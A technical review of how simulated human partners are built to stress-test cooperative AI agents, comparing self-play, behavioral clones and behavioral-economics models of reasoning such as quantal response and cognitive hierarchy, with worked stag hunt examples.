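# Generating realistic human partner populations for stress-testing cooperative AI

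## Why cooperative agents are tested with simulated people

A cooperative AI agent is a program that works with a person on a shared task in which both do well only if their actions fit together. Researchers have built such agents to cook in a shared kitchen in a video game, to play card games in which teammates trade hints, and to drive among human drivers. Before anyone relies on an agent, its designers want to know how it will behave with the different kinds of people it will meet. They can test it with real people, but such trials are slow, expensive, and hard for other laboratories to repeat. Most testing therefore uses simulated partners, which are programs that play the person's part. A partner population is a set of simulated partners that represents the range of people an agent will meet, and a stress test uses one to look for the agent's failures.

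Human trials are expensive, and they are also likely to miss rare failures. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people, each of whom played 200 timesteps with each agent. Suppose that some habit of a partner makes an agent fail in one game out of a thousand. If 73 people each play one game with that agent, the chance of seeing the failure is about 7 percent. In a million games after release, it will happen about a thousand times. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue that many realistic settings have a long tail of such rare cases, which no trial of reasonable size will reveal. They had tried human trials in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks earn points by delivering soups, but the players differed so much that only a huge sample would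 have given a clear result.

### Self-play and private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself, which are the easiest partners to obtain. The method has produced programs with superhuman skill at chess, Go and poker. When one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It offers no such guarantee in shared tasks, because the score depends on the partner's habits.

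An example from the philosopher David Lewis, retold in Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention*, shows the difficulty. When a telephone call drops, the two people can't reconnect if both redial at once or if both wait. In Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the original caller redialed and the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked just as well. Lewis used the word "convention" for a rule that people follow because they expect one another to follow it, even though a different rule would also have solved the problem.

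Suppose an agent learns to handle dropped calls by practicing with copies of itself. Training rewards any rule that reconnects the line, so one training run may settle on "the caller redials" and another on "the receiver redials". Both agents get perfect scores with their copies, but those scores don't show that the second agent will fail every time with someone from Oberlin, where the caller redials. If the person placed the call, both of them dial, and if the agent placed it, both of them wait.

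Cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately, reveals such private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports cross-play results in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs of the same method. One agent used a hint about a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

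Zero-shot coordination is cooperating with a new partner without having practiced together. Hu and colleagues used the term narrowly, for cases where both partners are agents whose designers agreed on a training method but could not agree on a strategy. Researchers now also use it for agents that meet people. The two senses require different tests. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play, meaning cooperation between agents from separate runs of the same training method, as necessary for success with people, because agents that fail at it are unlikely to cooperate with strangers. But good cross-play is not sufficient, since separately trained agents may agree on a habit that no person has.

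### Test partners and training partners

A human proxy is any simulated player that takes a person's place in a test. It is usually made by behavior cloning, in which researchers record people playing, train a model to predict each person's action from the situation they were in, and then let the model play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes the full range of current tests: self-play, cross-play, games with a cloned human proxy, and games with real people.

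All of these are uses of test partners, simulated or real players whom researchers pair with a finished agent to see how it performs. A training partner, by contrast, is a simulated player with whom the agent practices while it is still learning. Most published work concerns training partners. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of them about covering the space of possible partners, usually to give the agent more varied practice.

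Results about training partners do not carry over to tests. A training partner only has to improve the agent, and it may do that very well without resembling any real person. A test partner has to represent people accurately, and it should also be new to the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* against generating training and test partners by the same method, because the agent is then tested on much the same behavior that it practiced with.

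The choice of simulated partners matters because results with them often determine which agents are tested with people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) used a behavioral clone of human players, a set of self-play agents of varying skill and some untrained agents to select the agents for its human trial. If an agent scores poorly with such partners, it is not tested with people, even if it would have worked well with them.

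### What a stress test has to find

A low score does not by itself show that an agent has failed, since the partner may be to blame. A better measure compares the agent with the best that anyone could have done in its place. For an agent *a* and a partner *h*:

loss(*a*, *h*) = (best score any agent could reach with *h*) − (score *a* reaches with *h*)

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity cooperative regret. The best response to *h* is the strategy that scores highest with *h*. Researchers usually have to approximate it by training a second agent specifically for that partner, and if this training falls short, they underestimate the regret.

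A soup in Overcooked earns 20 points. Suppose an agent delivers two soups with a beginner, when the best any agent could do with that beginner is three, and five soups with a skilled player, when a well-matched agent could deliver ten. The agent scores lower with the beginner (40 points against 100), but its loss, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is larger with the skilled player (100 points against 20). This pattern may be common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who divide the agent's score by the best score instead of subtracting, found that the agents they tested did worse by this measure with expert partners than with moderate ones.

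Knott and colleagues point out that an adversary with full control of the partner could make it stand in front of the delivery counter and never move. No soup could leave the kitchen, so the best possible score and the agent's score would both be zero, and so would the loss. The test could not distinguish a superb agent from a useless one. A stress test that selected partners only for low scores would fill up with partners like this.

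Searching for partners that cause high loss can turn up partners who behave like no real person. For example, a simulated partner might cook well only after the other cook has walked twice around the left-hand pot. An agent trained for this partner learns to do this and scores highly, while every other agent scores nothing, so the loss is very large. But no person plays this way, so fixing the failure would help nobody. The expected loss from a failure in use is its loss multiplied by how often people behave in the way that causes it. A stress test therefore needs partners with whom success is possible and whose behavior some real people share.

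Even with a realistic partner, some loss is unavoidable. Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe a game in which two players each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. Suppose one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The best response to either is easy, but an agent that does not know which partner it has must lose something with at least one of them. The dropped call has the same structure. In a longer game the agent can watch its partner and adjust, so a loss in the opening moves may only mean that it does not know its partner yet, while a loss that persists is better evidence of a defect.

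### The weaknesses of copies and clones

An agent's own copy is a poor partner for testing it. Self-play training searches for the pair of strategies that scores highest together, so a well-trained agent is close to the best response to its copy. Its loss with that copy is therefore close to zero, however well or badly it would do with a person.

Other self-play agents follow different conventions from the agent being tested, but not necessarily human ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents did with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then ranked them again with simulated partners. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the ranking from self-play partners agreed with the human ranking at 0.70 in one kitchen and 0.10 in the other, where the method that did best with people came fourth. Cloned partners did better, at 0.90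 and 0.60. With only five methods, swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes the figure by 0.10, so the exact values mean little, but the gap between self-play and cloned partners in the second kitchen is wide. Partners that the team trained with extra rewards for chosen game events reached 0.90 and 1.00. This approach needs no human data, but someone must choose the right events beforehand.

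A clone learns what people do in the situations its recordings contain, so it is less reliable elsewhere. Sooner or later it makes a small mistake that leads to a situation the recordings hardly cover, where it is more likely to make another. How quickly these errors accumulate depends on the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that when actions are discrete, such as choosing a card, the accumulated error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and a suitable training method can sometimes remove the growth altogether. When actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel, the paper proves that the error of simple imitators can grow exponentially. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations limit the damage. This objection to clones should therefore matter more in driving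 than in cards.

Stress testing makes this problem worse because its purpose is to find unusual situations. The recordings usually show people playing with people, and an unfamiliar agent may lead the game into situations that no two people ever reached. If the pair then fails, the tester cannot easily tell whether the agent or the clone made the mistake. As a partial fix, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained their Hanabi clones further through self-play, with a penalty that kept them close to the recorded human style. The resulting proxies were stronger than the plain clones.

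### The case for a model of reasoning

Another kind of partner is based on a model of how people make decisions. The designer specifies what the simulated person wants, how far ahead they plan, what they assume about the other player and how often they make mistakes. The model uses these settings to choose an action in any situation, whether or not a recording of that situation exists. Knott and colleagues built a partner of this type for Overcooked and made the strong claim that, by design, such a model behaves sensibly in every situation as long as its settings are reasonable. Behavioral economists' models of limited strategic reasoning, which are fitted to choices in laboratory games, could supply these settings.

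An early driving simulation shows both the appeal of testing with simulated people and a gap in the approach. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) put a robot car behind two trucks on a three-lane road. To do well, the robot had to merge in front of a human driver, which works only if the driver makes room. It planned with one of two models of the driver, both first trained on data of the driver alone on the road. One was built on the assumption that the driver weighs progress against the risk of collision. It predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged. The other was a neural network without this assumption, and its training data contained no examples of the driver reacting to anyone. With this model, the robot waited for the car to pass. More data from mild encounters did not enable the network to predict what happens in a forceful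 one.

The "driver" in this experiment was a program, and at first it planned exactly as the reasoning model assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed it, in one case making it an aggressive driver that tried to stay in front. The reasoning model kept predicting that the driver would slow down more than it did. The robot still scored higher with this wrong model, because the error happened to offset the robot's planning only a few steps ahead. In a test partner, the same kind of error would be a problem, because if a simulated driver gives way where real drivers would not, the test misses the collision. A stress test therefore needs partners that act as people would in a new situation, rather than partners that merely act sensibly.

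### Four questions for every partner population

*Fit* is how well a model predicts human choices that researchers held out when estimating it. It is the easiest property to measure. It favors clones because the held-out choices usually come from the same games and the same kinds of players as the rest of the data.

*Coverage* is how much of the variation between people a population reproduces, including rare behavior. Good fit does not guarantee coverage, because a model that always makes the most common choice may predict well and still leave out the one player in fifty who causes the failure. Clones can also lack coverage when data is scarce. Knott and colleagues could not collect enough play from each person to clone people individually, so they trained all their clones on the same pooled games, and the clones differed only in their random starting points.

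*Transfer* is whether a model fitted in one setting still predicts people in another. Every test of a new agent requires some transfer, because nobody has yet recorded people playing with that agent. The best evidence that explicit models transfer better comes from outside games. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared ways of predicting how people value a lottery with two possible outcomes, and found that economic models carried over to new data sets more reliably than two popular machine-learning algorithms. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that the algorithms had predicted better within a single data set, and that it is still unclear how widely the result holds. Valuing a lottery also involves no partner, so it is very different from a cooperative task such as working in a shared kitchen.

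Few studies check whether the failures that simulated partners reveal recur with people. Related work gives reason for doubt. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that the success rate of an unchanged AI agent moved by nearly 9 percentage points when researchers swapped the language model that played its customer, so the difference came from the simulated customers. The check need not be large. Once researchers have found a situation in which the agent fails in simulation, they can start a game with people from that situation instead of waiting for a one-in-a-thousand event to occur by chance. Failures that people cause but the simulation never produced are harder to find, and finding them still requires watching the agent with many people.

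## Five models of reasoning tested on 142 laboratory games

Since the 1990s, behavioral economists have fitted models of reasoning to a simple game. Two people see a table of what each will earn for every combination of their choices. Each picks an action without seeing the other's pick, and they play only once. The game is very different from cooking soup together, but it isolates how a person acts on a guess about a stranger, which is one thing a test partner has to get right.

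The stag hunt is a cooperative game of this type. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone earns nothing, and one who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does. An agent that always hunts stag earns 4 with a copy of itself, the highest score in the game, so testing it in self-play would not reveal a problem. With a partner who hunts stag with probability *p*, it earns 4*p* on average, while an agent that hunts hare earns 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if *p* is above 3/4, and the models below give very different values of *p*.

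The traditional prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Two hunters who both choose stag are in equilibrium, but so are two who both choose hare, and the theory does not predict which will occur. Nash equilibrium also describes people poorly. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) pooled 142 laboratory games in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* and found that in 82 percent of them, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person had taken. In those games, a tester who relied on equilibrium partners would miss some of the actions that people take.

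### Noisy choice

People make mistakes, but they make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. Quantal response puts this into a formula. If *u*(*a*) is the payoff that a player expects from action *a*, the probability of choosing *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ × *u*(*b*)), where the sum runs over all available actions *b*.

The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. For example, a hunter who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. If λ = 1, this hunter hunts hare with probability e³ / (e² + e³), or 73 percent. The agent that always hunts stag earns 1.08 with this partner, but could have earned 3 by hunting hare.

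The hunter in this example has a false belief, since the other hunter may not be tossing a coin. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, removed the false belief by requiring each player to respond noisily to what the other really does, noise included. Write QR(*p*; λ) for the quantal response to an opponent who plays *p*. A quantal response equilibrium is then a pair of choice probabilities with

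*p*₁ = QR(*p*₂; λ) and *p*₂ = QR(*p*₁; λ).

This requirement makes a large difference in the stag hunt. A hunter who knows that others choose stag only 27 percent of the time has even less reason to choose it, and chooses it 13 percent of the time. A hunter who expects others to choose it 13 percent of the time chooses it 8 percent of the time, and the sequence settles at 6 percent, where expectation and behavior agree. The agent now earns 0.24, although λ is still 1.

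At higher values of λ the stag hunt has several such equilibria, including one where nearly everyone hunts stag. Wright and Leyton-Brown choose among them in the usual way, by tracing the solution continuously from random play at λ = 0. In a game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, this path leads to the equilibrium that is safer against an unpredictable partner, which here is hare. Partners built this way therefore mostly hunt hare because of the rule for picking equilibria, without any evidence about how people play.

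Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the errors, any behavior in any game of this kind matches some quantal response equilibrium. The exponential formula with a single λ is such an assumption, and it does rule out some behavior. Still, their result is a good reason to judge these models mainly by how well they predict new choices rather than how well they describe old ones.

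### Limited depth

A different explanation for departures from equilibrium is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the other player at all and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on:

*p*₀(*a*) = 1 / (number of actions), and *p*ₖ = best response to *p*ₖ₋₁.

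A level-1 player expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so they hunt hare. A level-2 player expects their partner to hunt hare and does the same, as do players at every higher level. The only players who hunt stag are half of those at level 0.

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested a version with levels 0, 1 and 2, in which players at levels 1 and 2 sometimes err and pick another action at random. Its four parameters are the population shares of levels 1 and 2 and an error rate for each level.

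A level-2 player in this model is certain that the other player is level 1. In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model*, proposed that players instead allow for everyone below them. The share of people at level *m* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ,

*f*(*m*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*m* / *m*!,

and a player at level *m* best responds to the mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions:

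*q*ₘ = Σ *f*(*j*) × *p*ⱼ / Σ *f*(*j*), with both sums over levels *j* below *m*.

People in this model make no errors, and its only parameter is τ, the mean depth of reasoning. At τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of people are level 0, 33 percent level 1, 25 percent level 2, and the rest higher. In the stag hunt, everyone above level 0 still hunts hare, so the share of stag hunters is e^(−τ) / 2 and the agent earns 2e^(−τ).

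### Noise and depth together

Two further models combine these ideas. In quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, there are again three levels, but players at levels 1 and 2 choose by quantal response. Level-2 players may also be wrong about how precise level-1 players are:

*p*₁ = QR(*p*₀; λ₁), *belief* = QR(*p*₀; λ₁₍₂₎), *p*₂ = QR(*belief*; λ₂).

Here *belief* is what a level-2 player thinks a level-1 player does. With two population shares and three precisions, the model has five parameters.

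Noisy introspection, from Goeree and Holt in 2004, has no fixed levels. Everyone reasons without limit, but each further step ("what do they think I think?") is noisier than the one before:

*p* = QR(QR(QR(…; λ/*t*²); λ/*t*); λ), with *t* greater than 1.

Eventually the precision is so low that the next step is nearly random, and the calculation can stop there. With λ = 1 and *t* = 2, a hunter chooses stag about 17 percent of the time. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) later introduced a related two-parameter model, in which a player's capacity to process information falls with every step. This model approximates level-k, quantal response equilibrium and Nash equilibrium in limiting cases.

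### The comparison on held-out games

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared all five models on 13,863 choices from ten studies published between 1994 and 2009. Most of the 142 games gave each player three actions, and nearly all were payoff tables with no story attached. The team left out another data set because its games had between 200 and 800 actions per player, which made the models too slow to compute. The same problem could arise in a video game.

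They divided the games into ten groups, fitted each model to nine of them, predicted the choices in the tenth, and repeated this for every group and for ten random divisions. They never fitted a model to choices from the games it was predicting, but the fitting data might have included other choices by the same people, so the procedure tests transfer to new games much more than transfer to new people. Holding games out mattered because the models' ranking on the games used for fitting matched their ranking on the held-out games only 45 percent of the time.

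The score was the probability a model assigned to people's actual choices, relative to random guessing. This is stricter than counting correct guesses, because a model that rules out a rare action is penalized heavily whenever someone takes it.

Quantal level-k was the strongest of the five models overall, and on most of the individual data sets no other model did significantly better. Models with only noise beat models with only limited depth on some data sets and lost to them on others, as one would expect if people show both. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) later reported a similar result for games in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue. A hierarchy with noisy choice fitted better than either the hierarchy or the noise alone.

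Nash equilibrium predicted play poorly even after the team allowed for players who choose at random. In the best fit, random choice made up well over half of the prediction. Nash equilibrium did much better on one data set whose participants were senior undergraduates in finance and accounting. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this unusual group may explain the difference. If so, a partner population fitted to one group of people could mislead a designer whose users come from another.

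The team then tried 29 versions of quantal level-k, varying the number of levels, the precisions and what players believe about those below them. They recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy, which keeps the Poisson shares and the mixed beliefs *q*ₘ of the cognitive hierarchy but replaces the best response with a noisy one:

*p*ₘ = QR(*q*ₘ; λ).

The model has two parameters, λ and τ, in both its definition and the table of results, although the paper's introduction also mentions a three-parameter model. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) includes a version with a third parameter, which adds an extra share of level-0 players. This version could be useful for a stress test because a designer can vary the number of non-reasoning partners while keeping the others' depth of reasoning the same.

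The recommended two-parameter model made the held-out choices about 10^110.5 times as likely as random guessing did, against 10^108.7 for quantal level-k, which has five parameters. These ratios are averages over ten held-out groups, and they are so large because each multiplies over about 1,400 choices. For a typical choice, the two-parameter model's probability was about 20 percent higher than chance, or 40 percent instead of 33 in a game with three actions. The two models differ by only about 0.3 percent per choice. Fit alone gives little reason to prefer one good model to another, and none of them comes close to predicting what a particular person will do.

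### What the fitted numbers mean

Camerer and colleagues recommended setting τ to 1.5 for new games because values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a much lower value for the same model, but their paper is inconsistent. Its introduction puts τ between 0.51 and 0.59, while its analysis puts it between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99 percent probability. The second range is preferable because the detailed results support it. *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses 1.5 to set up a cognitive hierarchy for 1,500 games that had no human data.

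The estimate of τ depends on how the model treats errors and on which data are used, so it is not a measurement of how deeply people think. The Poisson hierarchy has no errors, so any choice that is not a best response for some higher level must be assigned to a level-0 player, and noisy choices therefore lower τ. Once the model allows for noisy choice, the estimate rises to 1.12, and the implied share of level-0 players falls from about 48 percent to 33 percent for the same choices. The estimate was 1.43 for the oldest study and 0.22 for the four games with more than five actions per player.

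Wright and Leyton-Brown similarly warn that the best-fitting parameters of quantal level-k do not have their intended meaning. With payoffs in cents, the fitted precision of level-1 players was 0.16, but level-2 players believed it was 0.05. If one action is worth ten cents more than another, level-1 players choose it 83 percent of the time, but level-2 players expect them to choose it only 62 percent of the time. People may underrate each other in this way, but the low figure may also compensate for the model's assumption that level-2 players ignore level-0 players. A level-2 player who correctly allowed for both lower levels would expect the better action about 69 percent of the time, which is closer to 62 than to 83. A cognitive hierarchy includes this belief directly, which helps explain why the recommended model does better with fewer parameters.

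Some parameters could not be estimated precisely. In the level-k model with random errors, the estimated share of level-0 players was 18 percent, but anything from 1 to 42 percent was plausible, because a random choice may come from someone who always chooses at random or from a reasoner who made an error. The two are indistinguishable in a single game but are very different partners in a longer task. An agent can learn to work around one cook in five who always acts at random, but it can do much less if every cook is reliable only four times out of five. A designer cannot determine from one-shot games which of these populations to build.

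The value of the precision λ depends on the unit of payoff. The fitted value for the recommended model is 0.20 with payoffs in cents, so it would be 20 with payoffs in dollars. (The paper has this conversion backwards.) In Overcooked, nobody knows how many cents a point is worth to the player. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by rescaling payoffs so that the best action always has value 1 and the worst has value 0, which allows the same λ to be used for every game. But with only two actions, the rescaled values are always 0 and 1, so the simulated player errs just as often when a mistake costs a dollar as when it costs a cent. Quantal response was meant to capture the tendency to err less often when mistakes cost more, and the rescaling removes that tendency in two-action games.

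### What level-0 players do

In all the models with levels, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and each higher level responds to one or more of the levels below it. Changing the assumption about level 0 can therefore change what the entire population does. Random choice is a convenient assumption for level 0 because it needs no knowledge of the game, but it is often implausible. Few people would choose an action that gives everyone a low payoff as often as any other action.

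Direct evidence about level 0 is scarce and mixed. In one experiment that Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman rewarded people for choosing quickly and then let them revise, and the first choices looked random. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other written arguments for a choice, and classified the reasoning in the messages. The level-0 choices they extracted were clearly not random. The more sophisticated players also had fairly accurate beliefs about what the unsophisticated ones would do, which somewhat supports a model in which everyone reasons from the same starting point.

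Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for a better starting point that would work in any game. They considered six simple rules that a person might follow without forming a belief about the other player, and tested every combination. The best one used four:

- choose the action with the highest possible payoff;
- choose the action whose worst payoff is highest;
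- choose an action that could lead to the most equal outcome;
- in a symmetric game, choose the action that pays most if both players choose it.

The probability that a level-0 player chooses an action is proportional to *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵣ × *r*(*a*), where *w*₀ is the weight on random choice and *r*(*a*) is 1 if rule *r* recommends only that action. If a rule recommends several actions, each gets an equal share of the 1, and a rule that recommends every action is left out of the sum. Equality had by far the largest weight of the four rules, and random choice had nearly half of the total weight. Adding the other two rules improved the fit on the games used for estimation but worsened predictions on held-out games.

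The four rules improved the predictions of all three models the team tried. Level-k and the Poisson hierarchy gained most and nearly caught up with the quantal hierarchy. With the quantal hierarchy, every combination in the team's chart made the observed choices between 10^108 and 10^122 times as likely as chance did, so even the best set of rules cannot have raised the likelihood by more than about 2.4 percent per choice. This is a large gain compared with the differences among the better models of reasoning, which suggests that a designer with limited time should work on what unreflective partners do before refining how the others reason.

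The share of people classed as level 0 also rose as the rules improved. It was 32 percent when level-0 players were assumed to choose at random, 37 percent with the four rules, and 58 percent when the team added graded versions of the rules, which also account for the size of the payoffs. Many economists had assumed that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds. Wright and Leyton-Brown take their estimates as strong evidence against this, although a more flexible level-0 rule may also fit choices that some people reach by reasoning.

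Guarding against that requires a clear line between reasoning about the other player and not doing so. The two researchers drew one in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018). Roughly, a level-0 rule may combine both players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number, such as their sum or difference, but it may not keep the two payoffs separate. Someone who has only the sum cannot work out what the other player wants and then choose a reply. The researchers proved that no finite combination of such rules can reproduce a quantal cognitive hierarchy.

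In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) used this line of work to find out how much of human play requires reasoning about others. An earlier neural network, GameNet, had learned its level-0 rule from data and gave the best available predictions of human choices, but they proved that this rule was capable of reasoning about the opponent. They then built a network with a level-0 rule that could not do so. On its own, it predicted worse than the two-parameter quantal hierarchy with random level-0 players, but with one level of quantal reasoning added, it did as well as GameNet. People in these experiments therefore do seem to think about the other player. Adding second and third levels made the network's predictions worse, perhaps because it then overfitted the data.

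None of these rules covers conventions, because they use only the payoffs and ignore the actions' names and appearance. After a dropped call, redialing and waiting are equally good against someone who tosses a coin. A level-1 player is therefore indifferent and also tosses a coin, as do players at every higher level. A population of such partners includes no one who follows a convention like Oberlin's. An experiment by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, which Wright and Leyton-Brown also discuss, shows that this limitation matters in the laboratory. It used three games in which all actions had equivalent payoffs, so any rule based on payoffs has to predict the same level-0 behavior in each. The results were inconsistent with a single level-0 choice and a single distribution of levels across the three games.

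### The verdict on the stag hunter

The table shows how the agent that always hunts stag does with each simulated population. The best available score is 3 when partners are unlikely to hunt stag.

| Test partner | Partner hunts stag | Agent earns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 100% | 4.00 | 0 |
| Quantal level-1, λ = 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 6% | 0.24 | 2.76 |
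| Poisson hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 11% | 0.45 | 2.55 |
| Poisson hierarchy, τ = 0.73 | 24% | 0.96 | 2.04 |
| Poisson hierarchy, τ = 0.55 | 29% | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| Quantal hierarchy as fitted, payoffs in dollars | 16% | 0.65 | 2.35 |
| Quantal hierarchy as fitted, payoffs in cents | 46% | 1.86 | 1.14 |
| Poisson hierarchy, τ = 0.73, level-0 players hunt stag 80% of the time | 90% | 3.61 | 0 |

The agent's score depends heavily on the estimate of τ. The agent earns 0.45 at the old value of 1.5 and more than twice as much at 0.55. If a designer required an average of at least 1 point, the agent would pass with the estimate from the paper's introduction and fail with the one from its analysis. The unit of payoff matters even more. The same fitted model gives a score of 0.65 if the payoffs are in dollars and 1.86 if they are in cents, because people who stand to lose only a cent choose almost at random.

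The agent should have hunted hare even if the estimate of τ is wrong. As long as level-0 players choose at random, at most half of the partners hunt stag at any value of τ, and stag is the better choice for the agent only if more than three quarters do. An error in τ still distorts the size of the failure and could lead a designer to fix the wrong problem first.

Changing the assumption about level 0 can reverse the result. Suppose that level-0 hunters go for stag 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they are drawn to the largest prize. Level-1 players then expect 3.2 from stag and 3 from hare, so they hunt stag, as do all higher levels. The agent now earns 3.61 with no loss, while an agent that always hunts hare fails. Deeper reasoning now raises the stag hunter's score instead of lowering it.

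The four fitted rules do not go that far. Two of them favor stag, which has the highest possible payoff and yields the most if both players choose it. A third favors hare, which has the better worst case. The fourth, equality, favors neither, because both hunters earn the same whether they both choose stag or both choose hare. Together the rules predict a lean toward stag, but nearly half of the weight is on random choice, so the predicted share of stag hunters stays well below the 75 percent at which level-1 players would switch. That prediction rests on weights averaged over 142 games, most of them very unlike the stag hunt. A designer could check it by having a few dozen people play the stag hunt once. This would not determine τ or λ, but it would show fairly reliably whether the share of stag hunters is closer to a quarter or to nine tenths, and so whether the agent needs fixing.

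## Whether the fitted models hold in new games and against new opponents

Designers almost always need test partners for a task that is not in the data their model was fitted to. Whether they can rely on the model for that task depends on how well fitted models predict play in new games, by new people and against new kinds of opponent.

### 2,416 generated games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 1,208 payoff tables with two actions per player and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. Each table poses two decision problems, one for each player, for a total of 2,416. This is 17 times the size of the earlier collection of 142 games. The team recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished. Each played 20 different games, with a new anonymous partner every time and no feedback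 until the end, for a total of 93,460 choices. A point was worth one cent and only one game counted for payment, so participants could earn at most 50 cents on top of the fixed fee of two dollars.

The team scored each model by its completeness, which places it on a scale from random guessing (0 percent) to a neural network trained on the same kind of data (100 percent):

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

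The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an action, averaged over held-out games. The published figures average this score with a similar one based on R², which measures how closely predictions and choices rise and fall together from game to game. The network has no built-in theory of reasoning and takes the eight payoffs as input to predict the share of people who will choose each action.

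The next table gives the main results. The last column shows by how many percentage points each model typically missed. It is the square root of the average squared error, calculated from the figures in the preprint.

| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0% | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 points |
| Level-1, noisy and risk-averse | 82% | 15 points |
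| Level-2, with a separate belief about the other player's noise | 86% | 13 points |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% | 10 points |
| The same, with depth varying as well | 97% | 10 points |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 points |

Nash equilibrium had a larger typical error than random guessing, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action and people rarely do. Its score, 24 percent in the preprint, is positive only because Zhu and colleagues (2024) used R² alone for this one model. There is little room to improve on the network, because about 39 people chose in each game and chance alone moves the observed shares by six or seven percentage points.

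A completeness score also depends on how the games were chosen. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2018) fitted the Poisson hierarchy to 86 laboratory games from the collection that Wright and Leyton-Brown also used, and to 200 games with random payoffs. The model achieved 50 percent of the possible improvement over guessing in the laboratory games and 78 percent in the random ones. Experimenters design laboratory games to distinguish between theories, whereas random payoffs often produce a game with an obvious choice. Zhu and colleagues took a middle course by generating more games in which neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and leaving out games in which every equilibrium requires randomizing.

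The models in the earlier comparison left out risk aversion, a preference for safer payoffs. Fudenberg and Liang noticed this by examining nine laboratory games in which a machine-learning rule predicted the most common choice and the level-1 model did not. In each game, people preferred an action that paid almost as much on average as the level-1 choice but with less variation. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, adding risk aversion raised the noisy level-1 model from 77.5 to 82 percent. In the stag hunt, risk aversion makes hare even more attractive, since hare pays 3 for certain.

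Depth of reasoning made much less difference. Once the model allowed for risk aversion and for a mistaken belief about the other player's noise, level 2 reached 86 percent, level 3 reached 86.5 percent and a quantal response equilibrium reached 86 percent. This is probably because the fitted players expect others to be much less precise than they are themselves. In the 96 percent model, the average precision was 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for what the player expects of others. A player who believes the other player chooses almost at random behaves much like a level-1 player, whatever level the model assigns.

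### Noise that depends on the game

Accuracy rose from 86 to 96 percent when Zhu and colleagues stopped assuming that people are equally noisy in every game. They replaced each fixed noise parameter with a small neural network that computes it from the payoffs, and kept the rest of the level-2 model. Letting only the player's own noise vary gave 94 percent. Letting only the player's belief about the other player's noise vary gave 74 percent, less than with both fixed. More freedom should not make a well-trained model that much worse, so the low figure may reflect a training problem.

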